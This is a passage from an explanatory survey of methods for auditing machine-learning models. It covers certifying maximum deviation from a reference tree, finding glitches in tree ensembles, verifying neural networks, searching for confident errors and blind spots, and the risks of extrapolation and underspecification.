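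Queries can work better in practice than these guarantees suggest. Leaf E of the loan tree is rare among applicants, but it fills about 14% of the input space if credit scores range from 300 to 850, repayments from 0% to 100% of income and accounts from 0 to 60. The chance that fifty points drawn uniformly at random from these ranges would all miss it is less than 1 in 1,000. A flaw confined to narrow ranges of several features would be much harder to find.

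### Case studies of income and mortgages

Wei and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets. They built certification sets around the held-out cases and gradually increased the distance r. For each dataset, the reference was a decision tree with eight leaves.

The first dataset contains census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One leaf of the tree contains married, well-educated people with high capital gains, and the tree gives them a 99.6% probability of earning that much. The other model, an explainable boosting machine, gives its lowest scores in this leaf to people who are under 24, work few hours without pay, and report capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. Its curve for capital losses has an odd dip in that interval. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an artefact, although Wei and colleagues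 did not trace its cause. The search found the dip automatically, though someone reading the curves might also have noticed it.

The second dataset contains American mortgage applications from 2018. In Wei and colleagues' scenario, experts have approved the decision tree and are considering replacing it with a more accurate explainable boosting machine. The new model's probability of approval exceeds the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments are above 52% of their income. The tree gives these applicants a low probability, but the new model strongly favours anyone who requested a preapproval. An expert might decide that the tree is right to reject such risky applicants whether or not they requested one.

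The largest gap in the other direction reflects better on the new model. One leaf of the tree gives all its applicants the same 65.2% chance of approval. The new model gives a much lower chance to applicants in that leaf with an income of at most $28,500, debt payments of 52% of income, and a loan for the full value of a $120,000 property. The lower chance seems reasonable, and an expert might conclude that the tree is too crude.

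Wei and colleagues did not ask any experts, so these conclusions are only what they think an expert might say. The case studies show that the method can find extreme outputs worth discussing, but not how often people would judge those outputs correctly.

The third dataset, from the lending company Lending Club, shows how a model's form affects its extremes. The GAM's maximum deviation was much lower than logistic regression's because the GAM's curves flatten out, so very high debts have no more effect than moderately high ones. Logistic regression's score keeps changing as the values become more extreme. The largest deviation for logistic regression was for someone with an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%.

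The experiments also produced some more general findings:

- In the mortgage data, the maximum deviation of both the GAM and logistic regression was larger over the expanded sets than over the held-out cases alone. Running the models on the test data would therefore have underestimated it.
- In the income data, trees with nine or ten leaves had a maximum deviation of 11.4 points, and it remained moderate up to 26 leaves. In larger trees, it grew while accuracy stopped improving and eventually fell.
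- For random forests on the income data, the upper bound fell as more trees were added. Wei and colleagues suggest that averaging over more trees may make the forest smoother. In the Lending Club data, the bound stayed at about 70 points.

The upper bound can fall even when the true maximum does not. A drop in the maximum is certain only if the upper bound for the larger forest is below a deviation that the program found in the smaller one. Large deviations were also harder to find in larger forests, so the lower bounds were less informative.

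### What the maximum can miss or exaggerate

The result depends on the reference, and a company could choose one that hides its model's faults. Wei and colleagues recommend documenting the choice and suggest that using more than one reference may help.

Comparing two models hides any error they share. In the pneumonia project, for example, both logistic regression and the later GAM had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so comparing them would largely cancel out the mistake. Comparing either model with a constant reference would not. Leaving aside pair terms, the GAM would give its lowest possible risk to an imaginary patient with asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, because each of these lowers the score. A doctor who read that description would have good reason to be alarmed, but would have to notice three wrong entries among 46 features.

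Reporting only the maximum can also miss smaller faults. If a model has a gap of 60 points in one region and 50 in another, the program reports only the 60-point gap. Wei and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the extremes separately for each leaf of the reference tree.

Some of the inputs that produce large gaps are impossible. In the income data, the certification set allows a husband to be recorded as female, and some extreme cases include such combinations. In the Lending Club data, the debt ratio, income, interest rate and instalments are linked by fixed formulas, but the search treats them as independent, so it may report a large gap for a loan that could not exist.

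A program can exclude such inputs if someone writes down the constraints. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes programs that do this when they search tree ensembles for counterfactuals. Some of them also exclude inputs that are outliers relative to the training data. Excluding outliers makes sense when advising a rejected applicant, but a safety check that did so would miss the inputs it is meant to find. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish impossible inputs from improbable ones and would exclude only the impossible ones.

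Large deviations can also be harmless, as the mortgage example shows, so Wei and colleagues advise against simply choosing the model with the smallest maximum deviation. A model that copied the reference exactly would have zero deviation but would repeat all the reference's mistakes.

### Searching tree ensembles for glitches

A search can avoid depending on a reference by looking for behaviour that would be odd in almost any model. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where the output moves sharply one way and then back again as a single feature increases slightly. For example, a university's model might reject an applicant with a grade of 8.6, accept one with 8.65, and reject one with 8.7, although the applicants are otherwise identical. Any cut-off separates some applicants with nearly equal grades, but there is rarely a good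 reason for the decision to change back.

They call this a glitch and measure its size by comparing the outputs for three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature:

size = smaller of |f(x) − f(x⁻)| and |f(x) − f(x⁺)|, divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺

The output at x must be either higher than both others or lower than both. The dip for capital losses in the income model has this shape.

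Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four levels deep, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Vikriti, translates the problem into equations and inequalities for a standard optimisation solver. It handled most of the models they tried, including some with up to 1,000 trees. They also searched for the largest glitch in each of 15 models. The solver finished within 5,000 seconds for ten models, and for the other five it returned the largest glitch it had found by then.

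Almost every model had glitches. One model estimated the likelihood of breast cancer from measurements of cells. Its estimate dropped sharply and then rose again as the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries increased. More such points usually indicate a greater likelihood of cancer, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the drop was an anomaly. This is stronger evidence than Wei and colleagues' case studies because experts judged the output, but it concerns a single example.

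Looking for glitches also produces fewer false alarms than looking for any sudden change in a decision. Chandra and colleagues found 392 places around the test cases sampled for one model where a small change to the input altered the decision. In 389 of them, nearby training cases also had different labels, so the change might be justified. They found 23 glitches in the same search.

However, not every fault is a glitch. The loan tree changes from refusal to approval at thirty accounts and never changes back, so it has no glitch there. The asthma rule has none either, because asthma is a yes-or-no feature and cannot rise and fall. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from a lack of training data in part of the input space, but they have not tested this.

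Finding one extreme input does not show how much of the input space has the same problem. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents XCount, a program that counts the inputs at which a tree ensemble is sensitive to small changes. XCount solved 1,552 benchmark problems, while the next best program solved 721. Such a count could help distinguish a fault in one tiny region from a fault that affects many combinations of features, but it would not measure how many of a bank's applicants have those combinations.

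### Using a surrogate to certify a complex model

For an opaque model, it is tempting to compute the maximum deviation of a readable surrogate instead. Wei and colleagues explain what would make this valid. If f̂ is the surrogate and D obeys the triangle inequality, as the gap between probabilities does, then

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, f̂) + max D(f̂, f₀)

where each maximum is over the whole certification set. Suppose the surrogate is never more than 5 points from the complex model and never more than 20 from the reference. The complex model can then be at most 25 points from the reference. At the input where the surrogate is 20 points away, the complex model must be at least 15 points away, so the surrogate would also help to find real extremes.

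The second term is easy to compute if the surrogate and the reference are both readable. The first is harder because it requires uniform fidelity, a limit on the surrogate's error that holds for every input. High average fidelity is not enough. The four-rule summary of the loan tree has high average fidelity, but its 58-point gap in leaf E would make the limit from the inequality useless.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no method that explained a trained model and guaranteed uniform fidelity. They noted that proving such a guarantee might be no easier than computing the complex model's maximum deviation directly. One possible substitute is to train the surrogate to keep a high percentile of its error small, such as the 99th, instead of its average error. But the errors on the remaining 1% of inputs could still be any size.

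An exact surrogate already existed for random forests. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a forest into the smallest single decision tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. This tree can still be large, because many of its regions reproduce the forest's behaviour without helping to classify anything. Pruning these regions made the trees much simpler without reducing the quality of their predictions on six datasets, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input, and the pruned regions could include the forest's strangest behaviour.

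Finding the smallest tree is also slow for large forests. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, checking whether two single trees are identical is fast, but checking whether a tree matches a whole forest is NP-hard. The survey describes an easier version of the problem, in which the surrogate tree has to match the forest only in chosen regions, such as those that contain data. However, the guarantee then excludes the regions without data, where a safety check is most needed.

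### Progress with neural networks

Neural networks are harder to check than decision trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that exact checks of whether small changes to an input can alter a prediction are generally possible for decision trees, though they take a lot of computation, but not for the most advanced neural networks. When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, programs for verifying neural networks checked one network at a time, usually in a small neighbourhood around a single input. Computing the maximum deviation requires comparing two models over a much larger set of inputs.

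Verification programs have since come somewhat closer to this. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the best now work in broadly the same way. They calculate lower and upper limits on the values in each layer from those on the previous layer, until they reach the output. If the final limits are too wide to prove anything, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

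One of the competition's tasks, LinearizeNN, is very close to checking uniform fidelity. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate consists of several linear models, each covering one region of inputs. The program must prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the linear model throughout each region. A proof for every region would supply the missing term in Wei and colleagues' inequality. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

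Other tasks show a similar trade-off between network size and region size. The cersyve tasks cover every possible state of a control system, but their networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the programs check it only for changes to the pixels of particular images. A bank's model with 20 or 30 features falls between these extremes, so the competition's results don't show whether a program could verify it over the full range of its inputs.

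Until recently, the competition's standard format could not describe a property that involved several networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that can. Building a verifier has also become easier. Over two months, Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built most of the verifier that came second in 2026.

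Even with a suitable format, calculating separate limits for two networks can overestimate how much their outputs differ. For example, if all we know is that each network's output lies between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, even if the networks are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method that instead tracks the difference from layer to layer. For two copies of the same network, the difference starts at zero and stays there, so the method proves that they are equivalent. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also tracks differences, but between two runs of one network on different inputs, and searches for the largest difference in output.

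*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that these methods work best when the networks have the same structure and similar weights. It uses one of them to limit the gap between a network and a version that replaces some operations with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data. A company could also use them to compare a retrained network with the approved version. A decision tree has no layers to match with those of a network, so these methods would not help to certify a readable tree as a surrogate.

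Researchers have also obtained guarantees for explanations that are themselves parts of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for a circuit, a smaller part of the network that behaves like the whole. It joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then uses a verifier to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount. The proof covers every input in the neighbourhoods around a set of examples, the same kind of certification set that Wei and colleagues propose for images. But a circuit may be too complicated for a person to read, and inputs outside these neighbourhoods remain unchecked.

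Rounding also limits what these proofs can establish. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Ladner and colleagues now check each reported violation in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on rounding.

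## Searches for confident errors

A computer can find a model's most extreme outputs, but someone must still decide whether they are wrong. Other researchers look for a model's confident errors, called unknown unknowns. They pick some of its confident predictions, ask a person or a program for the right answers, and often use those answers to choose what to check next. Most of these searches use only the model's outputs, so they work on both interpretable and opaque models.

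### Paying people to beat a classifier

Advertisers do not want their ads to appear next to hate speech, so a firm might screen web pages with a classifier. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had classified as harmless. Checking only low-confidence predictions finds errors faster, but these are "known unknowns", errors on pages where the classifier was already unsure.

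Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to look for a classifier's errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page it misclassified. Other people the researchers trusted judged what the pages contained.

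At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers split the task in two to prevent this. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

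For comparison, other people inspected pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores, which usually turns up more errors than purely random sampling.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. In most errors from the sample, it was only narrowly wrong. The errors that the workers found also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the rest fairly well. That model did poorly on the errors from the sample, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error.

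The percentages may make the game look more effective than it was, because they leave out the pages that workers dropped. Workers saw how the classifier labelled a page before submitting it, and could drop any page it labelled correctly. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method.

Later projects varied the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded people for finding images classifiers got wrong. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program learns readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. Workers then see a rule and try to find a case that fits it but where the prediction is wrong.

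### Letting a bandit choose what to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues made the job easier by having a program pick cases from a fixed pool, so that people only supply the right label. Their example of white dogs labelled as cats illustrates the method's three steps.

The user chooses a class, such as "cat", for which wrong predictions have serious consequences. The pool then consists of every test image that the model labels "cat" with confidence above 0.65.

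Next, the program divides the pool into groups that a person can describe, such as white dogs or white cats. It lists frequent combinations of features and gives each a penalty. The penalty is low if the images in the group resemble each other, have similar confidence and differ from those in other groups, and if the description is short. The program repeatedly adds the combination that covers the most ungrouped images relative to its penalty, until every image has a group.

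Finally, a bandit algorithm decides which group to sample. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better. Here each group is a machine and each confident error is a payout. After drawing one image from every group, the algorithm always draws next from the group with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

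where n is the total number of draws and nᵢ is the number from that group. Suppose one group has yielded 45 errors in 90 draws and another has yielded 1 error in 10. Their values are 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 and 0.10 + 0.96 = 1.06, so the algorithm draws from the second group, about which it has less information.

Lakkaraju and colleagues adjust this formula because the program never draws the same image twice, so a group can run out of errors. They give older results less weight as the group shrinks. For example, a result from when 15 images remained counts two thirds as much once 10 remain. They also subtract a small penalty for texts that take longer to read.

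They tested the method on four datasets and allowed the program to check 20% of each pool:

| Dataset | Size | Difference between training and test data | Predictions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 10,000 | Some groups of negative sentences removed from training | "Positive" |
| Subjective and objective sentences about films | 10,000 | Some groups of sentences removed from training | "Objective" |
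| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Trained on electronics, tested on books | "Positive" |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black | "Cat" |

In the photographs, the algorithm sampled often from a group of white chihuahuas until none remained. It also sampled brown dogs often, but seldom white cats, which the model had seen in training. The algorithm did better than random sampling on all four datasets. It also did better than checking the least confident predictions or the cases least like the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues show these gains only as curves of the reward lost relative to an ideal choice of groups, so it is hard to tell how many checks the algorithm would save.

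They state two assumptions: confident errors cluster, and the available features can describe the clusters. Without these, no search can do better than a blind one. Because they use frequent combinations, a cluster must also not be too rare. The loan tree approves 64,005 past borrowers with a confidence above 0.65, and only five of them are in leaf E. The program would probably put those five into a much larger group.

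### Many finds of the same error

The bandit gets the same reward for finding the fiftieth misclassified white chihuahua as for finding the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this rewards finding the same blind spot repeatedly. When they gave a bandit the best possible choice of groups on cat and dog photographs, its first five finds were mostly striped cats near a cage. They also object that the reward ignores how well the errors found show the extent of a blind spot, and that an isolated error gets the same reward as one in a region full of similar cases.

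Their alternative rewards coverage:

coverage = sum over all cases x in the pool of c(x) × s(x)

where c(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction for x, and s(x) is the similarity between x and the nearest error found so far. An error close to an earlier find adds little. At each step, the program checks the case with the largest expected gain, which depends on how likely the case is to be an error and how much coverage it would add.

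On versions of the same four datasets, this search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit. It reached 48% to 74% of the coverage of a search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the bandit, which was not designed to maximise coverage.

Coverage is a good goal for getting a broad picture of a model's failures, but it steers the search away from rare ones. A wrong approval in leaf E would have hardly any similar cases around it, so finding it would add almost nothing to coverage.

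### Confident errors that the model has already admitted

If a model's confidence scores are accurate, 30% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.70 should be wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that finding such errors may show only that the scores are accurate. For example, the loan tree approves 4,800 past borrowers who defaulted, and all of them would count as unknown unknowns at a confidence threshold of 0.65. But the tree's confidence equals the repayment rate in every leaf that approves borrowers, so a bank that took this confidence into account would have expected 4,800 defaults.

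Maurer and Bennette therefore compare the errors found with the number that the model's own confidence implies:

discovery ratio = errors found ÷ sum of (1 − confidence) over the cases checked

A ratio of 1 means that the model was as reliable as its confidence suggested, and a ratio of 2 means that it made twice as many errors as its confidence suggested. Their own search rewards each error with ln(1/(1 − confidence)), which is 1.2 at a confidence of 0.70 and 4.6 at 0.99. It also has a penalty that favours finds that are spread out.

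They tested it on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each of the four datasets, with 100 checks per sample. On the cat and dog photographs, its median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two sets of film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

Maurer and Bennette also found that, in their samples, simply checking the least confident predictions in the pool achieved more coverage than the search designed to maximize it, the opposite of Bansal and Weld's result. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the coverage formula, which uses the model's confidence in the cases near an error instead of its confidence in the error itself. Many easily found errors just above the confidence threshold can therefore outscore a few severe ones.

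### Students whom a model confidently misjudges

*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) counts confident errors in models that predict which students will fail a course, which teachers could use to decide whom to help. The data came from six courses at a European university. Three were open online courses with between 2,423 and 18,702 students, and three were smaller courses that combined online preparation with classes. The researchers already knew who had passed, so they did not need a judge or a search to find the errors.

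A prediction was counted as confident if the probability of failing was at least 75% or at most 25%. In one online course, about 2% of the students, more than 300 people, received predictions that were confident but wrong. The rates were higher in the smaller courses, where models with similar accuracy differed in how often they made confident errors. Neural networks made more confident errors than unsure predictions, while random forests did the reverse.

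In the smaller courses, the models were more likely to make confident errors about students who often played and paused the videos. Galici and colleagues suggest that some of these students were reflecting on the material while others were struggling, and that the models could not distinguish the two groups. They see little point in using a second model to flag such students, because if the available data were enough to detect the errors, developers could use that data to improve the original model. Their own attempt to predict the errors from students' behaviour and demographic details explained little of the variation.

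They then asked 112 education researchers, most of whom had taught, about an imaginary screen that warned of possible confident errors. With no neutral answer to choose, 77% disagreed that the warnings would make them less confident in the model, and 79% disagreed that they would trust it less. This is a little worrying because the warnings raised trust even though the study gives reasons to doubt that anyone could produce reliable ones.

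### Rules that predict when a model is wrong

A second model may be better at finding a model's errors if it uses information that the first one ignores or uses badly. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) learned readable rules for the errors of two neural networks, one that answered questions about photographs and one that answered questions requiring common sense. The rules used words from the questions and correct answers, broader categories for those words, and, for photographs, captions and lists of objects produced by other programs. They kept only rules that were right at least 60% of the time on data held back from the rule learner.

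On questions about photographs, the program found 404 rules that covered 14.1% of the errors. One rule covered questions that began with "what" and mentioned a letter, which the network got wrong 82.7% of the time. Others covered reading clocks and counting objects in crowded scenes. On common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors. The rules include errors made at any level of confidence, so they describe blind spots in general, not just unknown unknowns.

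Gao and colleagues used 40 of the rules to send questions about written text to a network built for reading it. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.64% to 69.82%, partly because few questions were about text. The rules are better for diagnosing errors than for warning of them, since some depend on the correct answer, which isn't known in advance. One such rule is that the common-sense network tends to fail when the correct answer is an American state.

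### Benchmarks with known blind spots

In ordinary data, nobody knows how many blind spots a search has missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, a benchmark in which they knew every blind spot. They generated images of simple shapes and trained networks to detect whether an image contained a square. They created each blind spot by mislabelling all training images of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a blue circle. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

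They compared four programs that look for blind spots automatically, including their own, PlaneSpot. All four start from a network's internal representation of each image, in which similar images tend to have similar numbers, and look for groups of images with many errors. PlaneSpot first reduces the representation to two dimensions. Each program could report up to ten groups. A group matched a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images were inside it. A blind spot counted as found if its matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. Groups that matched no blind spot counted as false discoveries.

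Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs, planting blind spots such as "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals, and relaxed both limits to 50%. They could not count false discoveries in this version because the networks probably also had natural blind spots that nobody had listed.

| Program | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
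|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best program missed half of the blind spots in photographs, although the researchers had made these blind spots severe and relaxed the limits. All the programs did worse when a network had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, which contain fewer images. PlaneSpot ranks groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a small group tends to rank low even if the network gets every image in it wrong.

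The low false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look because almost every error in the generated images belonged to a planted blind spot, which left few scattered errors that could form a misleading group by chance. Plumb and colleagues also warn that a reported group can exaggerate a real weakness. If a network is right about 90% of zebras with people, a program could group the other 10% and give the impression that the network is always wrong about zebras with people.

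### Language models that propose failure groups

A cluster of images comes without a description, so many newer programs use a language model to describe what the images have in common. *CB-SLICE* criticises this practice because the language model has no connection with the reasoning of the model under study and may describe it wrongly. It instead searches within concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on human-readable concepts, so the descriptions come from the model itself.

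*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that locate objects in images. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of the images to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises.

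To test it, three researchers defined 42 groups of real failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching cases to them. For object detection, precision among the ten highest-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. However, the researchers replaced the models' outputs with the correct answers for every case outside the 42 groups. The benchmark therefore tests whether a program can recover failures that experts had already noticed, but not whether it can find new ones or ignore scattered errors. The check on each condition may also be too lenient. It looks for the steepest rise in errors over many short ranges of scores, some with as few as five cases, where a steep rise can easily be luck.

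People can also stay involved while labelling fewer examples. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues start with errors in detecting toxic comments. Their program chooses which errors to show an annotator, who says whether they belong to the same group. For several groups, the program needed only 2% to 10% of the available group labels to reach competitive accuracy. Some researchers also repair the model. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), a language model or paid workers find confident errors, and the researchers generate similar examples for retraining.

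### Chance patterns in automated audits

An automated behavioural audit runs a language model on many tasks, scores its answers and looks for patterns in its failures, with little or no human checking. A program can test hundreds of possible patterns in minutes, so some will look striking by chance. This probably happened with many of the patterns reported by Liu and Yang's auditor of stroke models.

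Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present a program called JANUS that tries to filter out such patterns. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the tasks, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it calculates the difference between the model's error rates on tasks with and without it. It then shuffles the yes and no labels at random to create decoys, which have no real connection with the errors. If R real properties and D decoys have a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings among the real ones is

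(L / K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, for example, a single decoy above the threshold gives an estimate of 41% if one real property passes, so that threshold is too low. Any property that passes must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on tasks kept back for this purpose.

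Repantis and colleagues used JANUS to audit the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of 160 questions, they had made some harder by requiring three steps to look up a code instead of one. JANUS confirmed that the model erred more often on these questions, with an error rate of 65% compared with 7.5% on the others. It also confirmed five other patterns, four of them closely related to the first. In samples of 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2, both public benchmarks, it confirmed no patterns, although another program had found groups with high error rates in both.

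Some of those groups may still reflect real differences. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for MuSiQue and 46 for LongBench v2 before JANUS found it in 80% of simulations. An audit of this size could easily miss a property that doubled the error rate from 15% to 30%.

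JANUS was not better than standard statistics either. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns by shuffling the errors, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of simulated LongBench v2 audits, compared with 1.4% for a standard correction for multiple tests. JANUS's rate fell by more than half with 1,000 decoys instead of 100.

### The threshold, the judge and the pool

A confidence threshold can exclude most of a model's mistakes from the search. A threshold of 0.65 would skip the loan tree's uncertain refusals in leaves B and D, although about 14,300 of the people refused there would have repaid. These wrong refusals make up three quarters of the tree's errors. Low confidence helps these applicants only if somebody reviews their refusals.

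Judges also make mistakes. Some of the "errors" that Gao and colleagues found were reasonable answers that the scoring program had rejected. For example, when asked where an apple was, the network answered "table", but the expected answer was "on desk". When the judges are paid workers, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each case, which helps catch careless mistakes but not mistakes that all the workers make. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes clinics that misdiagnose lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia because they have no CT scanners. A model trained on their records will repeat the mistake, and a doctor who sees only those records cannot correct it without new information, such as scans for a sample of the patients.

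A search through a fixed pool can find only the errors in that pool. *FailureAtlas* (2025) avoids this limit for image generators by building prompts from simple concepts and their combinations. It found 247,430 groups of failures in one generator, too many for anyone to read in full, including prompts as simple as "screwdriver". A larger budget would not help with the loan tree, because all five past borrowers in leaf E repaid, and a judge who checked every past loan would find no errors there.

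## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Most searches for confident errors are limited to inputs that somebody has already collected. A model in use also receives out-of-distribution inputs, which are rare or absent in its training data. Anyone can work out what a readable model will predict for these inputs, but researchers have to run a neural network on them or look for clues inside it.

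### The risk of a 90-year-old

Suppose a hospital has records of patients aged 20 to 60 with a certain illness, and the share who die rises steadily from 2% at age 20 to 10% at age 60. Four readable models fit these records about equally well but give different risks for a patient of 90:

| Model | Beyond age 60 | Risk at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with a last leaf for ages 50 to 60 | Repeats the last leaf | 9% |
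| Boosted GAM with a last step for ages 58 to 60 | Holds the last step | 9.8% |
| Linear model | Continues the slope | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Continues the slope in log-odds | 28% |

The GAM behaves like the tree because software usually sorts a continuous feature into bins, which turns its curve into a series of steps, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains. Other methods behave more strangely. In a demonstration in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), the predictions of support vector regression, an opaque method, drifted back to the training average, which here would be about 6%.

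The records cannot show which model is right. As *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) explains, inputs outside the range of the data do not affect the training error, so they do not affect the shape of the fitted model there.

The flat models are probably the most dangerous here, because a doctor who believed the 9% might send a 90-year-old home. Flat extrapolation can nevertheless look cautious. In Wei and colleagues' study of loans, for example, flat curves kept the GAM's maximum deviation low. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) criticises ordinary trees for extrapolating flat and linear models for extrapolating with too much confidence. It describes a tree that reports more uncertainty the further an input is from the training data.

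Extrapolation can affect explanations even of ordinary predictions. One common version of SHAP combines feature values from different cases, which can produce combinations that never occur. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) compares models that fit the same data but extrapolate differently, and finds that their SHAP values differ for the same ordinary case.

### Many models with the same test score

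In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar held-out accuracy. Which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed.

When a procedure is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models it produces may behave well on inputs unlike the training data and others badly, and accuracy on the held-out test does not show which are which. The asthma rule is a different problem, because it described a real pattern in the data that any accurate model would tend to learn.

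Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people infect others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

and early data determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 4.5%. Anyone can read both parameters, but reading them does not show which pair is right. That takes outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

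They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each group of such variants. All the models did about equally well on British test data. Their errors varied far more on non-British people, and a model's rank on the British data hardly predicted its rank on the non-British data (correlation 0.135). Chang and colleagues' contradictory GAMs are another case where the data did not determine a single readable model.

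Neural networks showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test (p = 0.007).

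### Counting brackets or nesting them

If equally accurate networks follow different rules, a look inside might show which rule each one follows. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They trained the networks to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data:

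- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Under the nesting rule, it must also be properly nested, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from the left.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". They disagree about "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes a bracket that was never opened. The researchers kept all strings on which the rules disagree out of the training data. They trained networks with different numbers of layers and attention heads, different penalties on large weights, different random seeds and different data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings.

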